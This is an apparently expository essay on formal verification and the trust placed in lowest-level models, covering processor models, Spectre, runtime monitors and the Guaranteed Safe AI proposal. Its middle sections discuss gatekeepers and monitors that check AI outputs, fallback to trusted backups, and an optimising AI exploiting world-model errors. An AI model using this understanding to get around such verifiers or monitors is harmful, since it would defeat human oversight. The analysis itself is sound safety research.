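Proving that a circuit meets such a contract is hard because the proof compares four runs. If two runs of the instruction-level model with different secrets produce the same list of events, then two runs of the circuit with those secrets must have the same timing. The proof requires knowing which instructions the circuit is executing at each moment, and establishing that takes much of the work of proving the processor correct. Lau and colleagues did this for the simple processor in Granite, but they note that none of the Spectre defences they cite has a verified circuit.

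Even without timing, a faithful model can be too large to read or reason about. Reid's solver needed about 500,000 lines of formulas to represent a 15,000-line microcontroller specification. In Arm's model, the function that looks up addresses in the page tables is over 500 lines long. Armstrong and colleagues wrote a simpler abstraction of address translation and proved that it agrees with the full model under stated conditions, such as 64-bit user mode with no virtual machines. People can reason with the simpler version as long as they check that those conditions hold.

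Ueyama and Shinagawa first wrote readable definitions that follow Intel's manual, then rewrote many of them to suit automatic solvers. The rewritten code is hard to compare with the manual by eye, so they used a solver to prove 509 equivalences between old and new pieces of code. With the new version, their tool could analyse 92% of 6,192 short instruction sequences within a minute each, compared with 76% with the old one.

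### Testing, monitoring and redundancy

Conformance testing requires no proofs, but it does require a specification that a computer can use to decide whether what a chip did was allowed. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, call such a specification "executable as a test oracle". A specification often allows several results, so the test cannot simply compare the chip's result with a single prediction. If the specification forbids something that a chip did, either the chip has a bug or the specification is not a sound abstraction of it.

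Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod observe that each of the major successes in this field took a large group many years. Language models helped write sail-x86 in four weeks, which suggests that they have made writing a machine model much faster. But sail-x86 does not formally model floating-point arithmetic or several processors sharing memory, and its development relied on a mature language and tools.

Engineers can replace some of the testing with proof by verifying the processor's circuit against the instruction-set model. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) does this using a Sail specification. Engineers at Arm compared specifications with circuit designs by bounded model checking, and Reid (2016) reports in slides that they found complex bugs but had not yet proved their absence. A complete proof would rule out design errors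 like the one in the Cortex-A9, but not Rowhammer or faulty cores, which come from physical effects that the circuit description, like the instruction-set model, leaves out.

A runtime monitor checks an assumption while the system runs. Suppose the proof for a lift assumes that the car stops within one second of losing power. A monitor can measure the speed after one second and keep the door locked if the car is still moving. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives such checks from the model used in a safety proof and proves that they are sufficient. The additional proof work is moderate, and the checks are often short enough to read. But a monitor needs a reliable sensor, and it must detect the problem while a safe response is still possible. Monitoring is of little use against Spectre, because stopping the program does not undo a leak.

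Redundancy suits random faults better. Server memory commonly stores extra bits that can correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two, although researchers have built Rowhammer attacks that get past this protection. Running a calculation on two cores and comparing the results can expose a faulty core, but takes roughly twice the computation. The software proof hardly changes, but it now assumes that the two cores will not fail in the same way. That assumption is reasonable for manufacturing defects in separate chips but not for errata, because chips of the same design have the same design errors.

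## Abstraction hierarchies for world models in AI safety

A proof about software can stop at a model of the processor, but an AI system that runs a power grid or designs molecules can do harm far outside any computer. A proof that such a system is safe also needs a model of whatever the system can affect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building such proofs from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of an accident. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

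The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier checks each plan or program the system proposes before anyone carries it out. This avoids one objection in Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large to reason about formally. But a plan that is safe in a wrong world model may be dangerous in reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it:

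| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The training data and the design of the AI system contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts |
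| 4 | Models of real phenomena, formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None. The proof covers every possible world |

One system can combine several levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of society. Level 4 would extend a refinement chain like seL4's down to physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, to reach Level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because engineers normally justify such models by measurement, not by proof from particle physics.

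### The definition of sound abstraction

Dalrymple and colleagues define sound abstraction in a footnote, with the condition

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

The symbols have the following meanings:

- X is the set of detailed states, and f: X → ΔX describes how they change. ΔX is the set of probability distributions over X, so f(x) gives the probability of each state that may follow x.
- A is the set of abstract states, and a: X → 𝒫A pairs each detailed state with a set of abstract ones.
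- g: A → ΔA describes how the abstract states change.
- ∘ means "and then", reading from left to right. Mathematicians often read it the other way, but then the two operations would not fit together.
- ⪯ has no definition in the footnote. The natural reading is that the right-hand side allows everything that the left-hand side can produce.

On the left, the real system takes a step and we then describe the result in abstract terms. On the right, we describe the starting state in abstract terms and then take a step in the abstract model. The condition is a probabilistic version of the step condition for backward simulation (also called "reverse simulation" in the footnote). If every detailed state belongs to exactly one abstract state, as in the example below, the step conditions for forward and backward simulation are the same.

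For example, suppose a battery's temperature x is between 0 and 100 degrees. At each step it moves to 80 degrees with probability x/100, and otherwise to 20. The abstract model has two cells, "cool" (below 50) and "hot". From 10 degrees, the probability of being hot after one step is 10%, and from 40 degrees it is 40%. Both temperatures are in the "cool" cell, so the abstract model has to cover both probabilities.

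A single distribution can't do that. If g(cool) gives "hot" a probability of 10%, it is wrong at 40 degrees. Taken literally, the footnote therefore rules out this two-cell model, because g returns only one distribution for each abstract state. The formal definition in the paper's appendix instead lets a world model return a set of distributions for each state and action, so g(cool) can contain every distribution that gives "hot" a probability between 0% and 50%, and g(hot) every distribution that gives it between 50% and 100%. The result is a sound interval Markov decision process.

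The abstract model is also imprecise. It guarantees only a 50% × 50% = 25% probability that a cool battery stays cool for two steps. The real probability is always above 40%, because a battery that has just cooled to 20 degrees has an 80% chance of staying cool.

### Building up from physics

Dalrymple and colleagues call Level 4 very ambitious but give reasons to think it is possible. The known laws of physics appear to be completely accurate for anything that present AI systems can do. Scientists also already model fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms, so a proof could work up one layer at a time. They expect the amount of computation required to be one of the main obstacles.

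Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, disputed this in the comments, citing physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model and general relativity together account for everything in everyday life. Another participant replied that nobody has explained how water freezes starting from quantum field theory without using observations of real water to choose the approximations. A third, who had worked on molecular simulation, thought that a computer with unlimited power running the theory would give the right freezing point, and that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out. This participant was still inclined to agree with the pessimism about formal verification.

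The disagreement was mostly about whether the laws are right, but Level 4 also needs a proved error bound for every step from one layer to the next. For water, even the first step is out of reach. According to the third participant, supercomputers can simulate about two of the particles in an atomic nucleus from first principles, and an oxygen nucleus has 16.

Omohundro's own example suggests an easier goal. Engineers design bridges using rules and tables of material properties, and a system such as Lean could check that a new design follows them. The proof would be useful, but its lowest-level model would be the engineering rules, which people trust largely because of experiments and experience. Such a proof is closer to Level 3 on the scale above.

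Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that would verify, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below some bound. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell with two billion atoms, which the researchers chose because a human cell would have been too difficult. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need a starting state, and Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring such proofs means asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

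One of Dickson's readers called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving this requires a list of pathogens and a model of the machine, but no model of the body. The objection is fair for the synthesiser, but the paper also makes the broader proposal.

Some properties of a physical system can be proved without simulating it. Omohundro points out that conservation of energy limits how far a mass on a spring can move, however long it swings. Supporters have similarly suggested checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This abstraction would be crude but possibly sound, and it would reject some useful gene therapies. It would cover only infection, and Dickson notes that a sequence could also do harm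 if someone inserted it directly into a person's DNA.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to make a large difference to modelling until it far surpassed human experts. AI has since become extremely good at proofs, and Levent Alpöge used Claude to find the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Modelling has made some progress too. Claude wrote most of the sail-x86 processor model in about four weeks, but it worked from Intel's manual, and no such manual exists for a human cell.

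### Models of people

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest modelling people nondeterministically, so that the world model gives each person a set of possible behaviours and the verifier has to check that the specification holds for all of them.

Whoever builds the model has to choose which behaviors it allows. Suppose an AI system proposes sending a repair crew to an electrical substation. If the model allows the crew to do anything physically possible, that includes deliberately blowing up the substation. The model is sound, but the verifier can't prove the plan safe. It can't prove that doing nothing is safe either, because the crew might go there anyway. If the model includes only crews that follow their instructions, the proof may succeed, but it then relies on the assumption that real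 crews do so, which could be false. Abrial's bridge model similarly assumed that drivers stop at red lights.

The same problem arises with software. A commenter on Dickson's post describes a program that sends ordinary-looking requests to someone else's database server and happens to trigger an unknown bug. A sound world model must either contain the server's code, including the bug, or allow the server to do anything.

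Some domains allow a useful compromise. A power grid operator, for example, needs limits on total demand, which are much easier to establish than limits on what one customer will do. Supporters of the approach tend to favour applications like this, and some accept that it does not suit chatbots. Dickson explains, using the example of misinformation, that whoever builds the model can't know where a chatbot's answer will end up, so it isn't clear whose minds to model.

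Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies to the complaint that the world is too complicated. The first is that every approach to AI safety assumes something about the world, and a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, and would rather people studied specific threats directly. The second is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a dangerous system needs to know only one way to cause harm, while a safety guarantee has to cover all of them.

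### The error per step

A world model can also be slightly wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this uncertainty in the guarantee. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, then it meets it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, the guarantee is 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000. At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. A 99% guarantee for a year would need an ε of about three in ten billion.

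The bound is pessimistic in that many model errors do no harm. But like the per-step bounds on failure in random systems, it requires the chance of an error at each step to be at most ε whatever has happened before. If ε only limits the chance averaged over all runs, the errors at different steps might all occur in different runs, and the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is 90% after 1,000 steps and zero after 10,000.

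The formula takes ε as given. In principle, one could prove a bound on ε from a more detailed model, but that model would have its own error. One could also estimate ε by testing the model against reality. If 30,000 independent steps produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that ε is at most 0.0001. Showing that ε is at most three in ten billion with the same confidence would take about ten billion error-free steps. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work on learning world models with a measurable abstraction error, which could help determine ε.

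Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a Bayesian approach, in which a neural network estimates the probability of each theory given the data. The guarantee can then account for several theories at once. More computation should improve the estimates, but it can't help if the right theory isn't among those considered.

I think the most serious problem is that an AI system chooses its own actions. Suppose a world model is right about 9,999 plans out of 10,000 but wrongly predicts that the remaining one will work better than all the others. Random testing would show an error rate of 0.0001, but a system that searches for the best plan would pick the bad one every time, even with no intention to deceive. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, similarly concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe to use.

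### Leaving the model's domain

Physical theories are reliable only under certain conditions, so Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification require the system to stay within those conditions. This requirement is easy to satisfy for fundamental physics. Omohundro puts the limit at about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, while chemical bonds involve less than ten electronvolts. Cosmic rays sometimes exceed the limit, but an AI system would need something like a large particle accelerator to do so deliberately.

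A model of traffic or a market is valid under a much narrower range of conditions, and an AI system can push conditions outside that range just by performing its task. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to sharing the road with them. They advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

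They propose monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a simpler, trusted backup if observations contradict the model. They also suggest approving the system for a limited time and verifying it again before renewal. Limited approvals make each proof easier, but don't by themselves reduce the total risk. Ten approvals of 1,000 steps each, with ε = 0.0001, still give only 37% over the full 10,000 steps. Re-verification improves on that figure only if people find and correct errors in the model between approvals.

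### Predicting interventions

An AI system's actions change the world it is predicting, so its model has to predict the effects of interventions correctly. A model can fit past observations perfectly and still get those effects wrong.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a person's risk score for heart disease is their LDL cholesterol level minus their HDL cholesterol level. The abstract model contains only the total of the two. In a population where everyone has three times as much LDL as HDL, the score is always half the total, so the abstract model predicts it perfectly. A person with 150 units of LDL and 50 of HDL has a total of 200 and a score of 100. If a drug raises this person's HDL to 100, the total rises to 250 and the abstract model predicts a score of 125, but the actual score falls to 50.

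In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern (also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*) defined a condition that rules out such models, called causal abstraction. Let M_L be the detailed model and M_H the abstract one, and write M[i] for the outcome in model M after an intervention i, which sets some of the variables to chosen values. The map τ translates detailed states into abstract states, and ω translates detailed interventions into abstract ones. The condition is that, for every permitted intervention and all background circumstances,

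τ(M_L[i]) = M_H[ω(i)]

This condition requires that we get the same answer whether we intervene in the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify first and intervene in the abstract model. It has the same structure as the footnote's condition, with interventions in place of time steps, but it requires equality where sound abstraction requires only inclusion. The cholesterol model fails because "raise the total by 50" can mean different things. Adding 50 units of LDL gives a score of 150, while adding 50 units of HDL gives 50. We could repair the model by keeping both variables. We could also keep only the total and let the score be anything from 50 to 150, which would be sound but much less informative. Beckers and Halpern later worked with Frederick Eberhardt on an approximate version of the condition.

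Causal models matter for the safety specification too. Dalrymple and colleagues tentatively define an event as harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. To check this, the verifier has to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult with a coarse model. Suppose that a sound model puts the probability of an injury between 10% and 40% both if a robot carries out its plan and if it does nothing. The plan may make no difference, but the verifier can't rule out that it raises the probability of an injury by 30 percentage points.

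### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a British research funding agency, has put £59 million into developing these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched and that has been running since mid-2024. According to the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. Showing this was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

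The plan had three parts: mathematical tools, specialised AI systems that could use them, and applications. For the applications, ARIA (2024) planned to fund ten teams with £5.4 million, followed by a second phase worth £8.4 million.

Rapid progress in AI led ARIA to drop much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its work on specialised systems because general-purpose models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the tools. ARIA later dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, partly because AI with dangerous uses had become openly available. This weakened the case for demonstrating a safer way to give people access to it. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also considers a timely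 international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

The tools include a common language for world models, which should be able to combine software with continuous motion, random events and nondeterminism. The theory teams aim in the long term to produce sound overapproximations of many different domains. The SAILS team has interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the team is working with companies to build and test applications, and reports no proved guarantee for a working supply chain yet.

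Most of the new applications money, £22 million, goes to eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. These projects avoid the hardest modelling problems, because a proof about software can start from a description of a processor and needs no model of a cell or a society. They also have a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme that put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers.

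Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, which will leave the specifications and assumptions as the main things people have to trust. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people examine them, for instance by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. It is due to end in late 2027.

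## Does refinement only move trust to the lowest-level model?

Every chain of refinements ends in a model that nobody has proved to match reality. This suggests a sceptical argument against the whole method:

1. A refinement proof relates two models.
2. A real system is not a model.
3. So no refinement proof covers the last link, between the lowest-level model and the real system.
4. So the guarantee about the real system is no better than our trust in the lowest-level model.
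5. So the proof has only moved trust from one model to another.

Adding a more detailed model at the bottom does not answer the argument, because that model also needs a link to reality, as would any model added below it. Steps 1 to 3 are right and step 4 is nearly right, but step 5 does not follow from them.

### Two models and a machine

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) illustrates step 1 with a program for factoring numbers. Given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it answers 1 and 14. This meets the specification, and someone could prove that the program always will, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. Smith would call such a proof a proof of "relative consistency" rather than correctness, because it shows only that two descriptions agree.

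Step 2 is the basis of the philosopher James Fetzer's famous attack on program verification. In *Program verification* (1988), he argues that people can prove theorems about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. He concludes that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

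The article provoked many angry letters, which Barwise (1989) reviews in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Bevier, Young and a different Smith replied that if one describes a computer in enough detail, down to its logic gates, the difference between a physical gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter. If it did matter, they argued, physical science would be impossible too. Barwise observes that both sides accepted that mathematical certainty applies only to the model, but disagreed about how damaging this is. He thinks it is no more damaging for programs than for any other applied mathematics, and probably less, since people built the computer and understand it well.

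The dispute was also about what verification had promised. Barwise quoted Tony Hoare's 1969 claim that one can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. A reader pointed out that Barwise had dropped Hoare's words "in any given environment", which make the claim conditional on the compiler and the hardware. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the physical machine or a mathematical model of it, and that Fetzer's objection applies only if it means the physical machine. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the objection works only against someone who claims that proof makes testing unnecessary. That seems right, and few people who verify software make that claim.

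VIPER, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence designed for safety-critical uses, is an example of the gap in step 3. Its designers wrote models of it at several levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the circuit. Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, reports errors in the top two models that did not appear in the chips. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different design documents. Cohn also had to translate a diagram of the third level into formulas, and at first swapped the names of two lines. She deduced plausible-looking results from the faulty version before she happened to notice the mistake. VIPER was advertised as having been proved to conform to its specification, although Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near the level of the circuit.

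Cohn adds that nobody can apply a proof to the designers' intentions either. So the chain has an unproved link at each end, but the five-step argument covers only the lower one.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, suggests a way around the lower link. If a system should satisfy P whenever its hardware works, one can prove the statement "either the hardware has failed or P holds", which remains true when a chip breaks. This helps with diagnosis, because if P is false, the operator should call a hardware engineer and not a programmer. But the theorem still contains the unproved link, as an exception. "Failed" also has to cover every departure from the model, including design errors. A chip with a design error would count as failed even when new, and replacing it with another of the same type would not help.

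### How far the guarantee depends on the model

Step 4 needs some adjustment. Smith holds that every abstraction distorts its subject to some degree. Ladkin disagrees, because calling a jacket red leaves out its size and pockets but says nothing false. A lowest-level model can likewise leave out a great deal and still be true. It can even be false in places, because the guarantee depends only on the parts of the model that the proof uses. For example, if a processor model describes division wrongly, the guarantee for a program that never divides is unaffected.

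The guarantee also depends on the stated property and the proof checker, not just the lowest-level model. Suppose we estimate the chance of an error that matters at 3% for the model, 2% for the property and 0.1% for the checker, and we rely on nothing else unproved. The chance that the guarantee is false is then at most 5.1%, whether or not the errors are independent. A perfect proof checker would lower this bound only to 5%, so most of the remaining effort should go into the model and the property.

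### When trust shrinks and when it grows

Step 5 treats trust as a fixed quantity. To tell whether a proof has reduced it, we have to compare what people relied on before and after the proof. When the seL4 team extended their proof to machine code, a model of the processor's instructions replaced the compiler and the definition of C in the trusted base. This was an improvement because the model is much smaller than the compiler and researchers had tested it against real chips.

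A smaller model helps because people have to read it. Lau and colleagues criticise earlier work on processor leaks because its methods assumed that the processor computes correctly, so anyone relying on the result still had to audit the whole circuit design. Granite proves correctness and secrecy together, so the design no longer has to be trusted.

It also helps if many proofs share the same trusted parts. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) uses a large computation to settle a question about sorting, and lists what a reader must trust. The list includes the hardware, the operating system and Isabelle's proof checker, all of which serve many other purposes. Only the formal statement of the problem is specific to this work. The program that checks the computation's results is not on the list because it has been proved correct. Sharing does mean that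 one error in a popular processor model can undermine every proof that uses it, but each new project that uses the model is another chance to find the error.

Stability matters because test results apply only while the thing tested stays the same. Most of a processor's instruction set stays the same for years, while software may change every week. An instruction is also easy to test on a chip, but nobody can test in the same way whether a kernel always keeps two programs apart. Even the easier tests have limits. *BEHAVE* (2026), which presents AI agents for designing and checking hardware, acknowledges that replaying a model's runs on the actual design may reveal a mismatch, but that successful replays do not prove the two match on every run.

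Proofs can also remove mistakes altogether. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) point out that bugs arise where the developers of neighbouring layers make subtly different assumptions. Proving both layers against one model of the interface exposes the difference. They did this for an application, its device drivers, a compiler and a processor, and combined the results into one machine-checked proof.

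Refinement can also add to what must be trusted. Suppose the only assumption in the lowest-level model of a lift is that the car stops within one second of losing power, which a technician can check with a stopwatch. An engineer then adds a more detailed model underneath, with brake pads, cables and 40 numerical constants, and proves that it refines the simple one. "The car stops within one second" is now a theorem, but it depends on those constants, some of which nobody has measured in this lift. This does no harm if the technician keeps using the stopwatch, but if the operator cancels that test because of the theorem, the guarantee is weaker than before.

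Cohn expects more concrete models to correspond more convincingly to real devices. This is reasonable for chips, where the lower levels are closer to what the factory makes, but extra detail alone doesn't show that a model matches the device. Extending a refinement chain may also require another tool. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) distinguish the number of layers a proof covers from the amount of tool code that people must trust. A proof that uses a new, unproved tool to cover one more layer may increase the amount of code that people must trust.

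### What auditing the small model shows

The abstract model at the top of a chain may fit on a page, but reading it carefully cannot show that the detailed model is right or that the system is safe.

Jaeger and Hardin describe an example from PKCS#11, a standard interface for devices that store cryptographic keys. Such a device encrypts and decrypts messages but should never reveal a sensitive key. To share key K with another device, it exports K encrypted with a second key, W. In a model that treats encrypted keys and encrypted messages as different types of data, one can prove that no sequence of calls reveals a sensitive key. But in the real devices, both are strings of bits, so an attacker can obtain K by exporting it encrypted with W and then asking the device to decrypt the result with W as if it were a message.

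An auditor could study that model for weeks without finding this attack, because the model rules out the call that makes the attack possible. An attempt to prove that the device refines the model would have failed at that call.

A refinement proof carries the property down to the detailed model, but the relation between the two models determines what the property means there. In the simple lift model, the car never moves with the door open. The detailed controller sends a command to close the door and starts the car at once, although the door takes three seconds to shut. If the relation counts the door as closed once the controller has sent the command, every step of the controller has a match in the simple model, and the proof succeeds even though the car sets off with its door open. If the relation counts the door as closed only when a sensor on the latch reports it, the proof fails, because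 the simple model has no step in which the car starts with the door open.

To trust a finished proof, a reader therefore still has to examine the property, the lowest-level model, and the part of the relation that defines the property's terms in that model. The proof checker has verified the rest, so the reader can skip the intermediate models and the invariants, which numbered more than 150 in the first seL4 proof.

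This saves work only if readers can tell the two kinds of material apart. Baumann and colleagues found that the tool they used on PikeOS made no visible distinction between requirements and the auxiliary statements that help the prover. They recommend putting the two in separate files where possible, because certifiers have to know exactly which requirements have been verified.

Sometimes the reader does not need to audit the small model either. Suppose the final theorem is about the lowest-level model alone, such as "whenever the speed is above zero, the latch sensor reports that the door is shut". The small model was then only a step in the proof, and a mistake in it can do no harm. It needs an audit only if it serves as the specification, as it does in seL4. Even then, the audit covers only what the specification includes. VIPER's top-level specification left out how the chip resets and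 how it stops waiting for memory that does not respond, so no proof against that specification could establish that the chip does either correctly.

### Testing the simple model directly

Another option is to skip the detailed model and test whether the real system behaves as the simple model allows. The test exercises the software, compiler, chip and wiring together, so it can reveal a fault in any of them, including faults that no model describes. A simulation can't replace the real system here because, as Smith points out, it is also built from a model and so can't be used to check how well that model fits the world.

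Direct testing still covers only the runs that somebody tries, but this matters less if similar cases behave alike. A brake that stops an empty lift and a full one in under a second will probably stop a half-full one too. Software can fail in one case even if it works in similar ones, and Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Testing every case is rarely possible. A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

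Direct testing is therefore better for a measurable quantity that varies smoothly, particularly if a more detailed model would rest on guesses. Proof is better for software, for rare combinations of events, and for systems with attackers, who will look for the one case that the tests missed. Proof may also be the only option for a system that nobody can try in real use, such as Smith's example, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. In that case, though, the model of an enemy attack would have been as hard to test as the defence system.

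Most machines need both proof and testing. For the lift, one would prove that the software keeps the door shut for a second after power-off, and test with the stopwatch that a second is enough. The seL4 developers also test their verified kernel. Paulson, citing Gerwin Klein, one of the project's leaders, reports that they test the code assumed correct in the proof, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test functions that have been proved correct, to check that the interface is what people intended.

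### Things that have to fit the model

How much the unproved last link matters also depends on what happens when the model and the thing disagree. In *Modeling in Engineering and Science*, the engineer Edward Lee writes that a scientist wants a model that fits a given thing. If a gas does not obey Boyle's law, which relates its pressure to its volume, the law is at fault. An engineer often wants a thing that fits a given model, and Lee calls a piece of silicon "just beach sand" if it does not behave like its logic design.

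This favours chips because a manufacturer can make the lower link hold by testing each chip, throwing away the ones that fail and changing the design if too many do. When an ecosystem departs from its model, the modeller has to revise the model and redo any proof that relied on the part that changed. Smith's main example is a similar case. In October 1960, an American radar station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The program had done what its model required, but the designers had not allowed for the moon. Barwise expects the same trouble with models of users, and says that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

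The same chip can fall on both sides of this distinction. In the late 1970s, Lee programmed Intel 8080 processors to control robots that moved blood samples around a hospital laboratory. Each instruction took a known time, from 4 to 11 clock cycles, so Lee could time a valve by counting instructions. If an instruction had taken longer than specified, the fault would have been in the chip. Makers of modern processors promise the results of instructions but very little about their timing. An engineer who needs the timing has to estimate it by studying the chip, almost as a biologist studies an animal, and if the chip doesn't match the estimate, the error is in the estimate. A proof about results therefore has a firmer basis than a proof about timing on the same processor.

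Lee objects to treating processors as if they were found in nature. Lee and colleagues have shown that engineers can design processors with precise, controllable timing, using modestly more hardware and without losing performance. Systems outside computing can sometimes be changed to fit the model too. A world model for a warehouse robot is easier to trust if a locked fence keeps people out than if the model has to predict where they will walk. Someone still has to check the fence, but that is much easier than checking a theory of human behaviour. Ecosystems and economies can rarely be changed in this way, so a proof about them depends much more on how well the model happens to fit.
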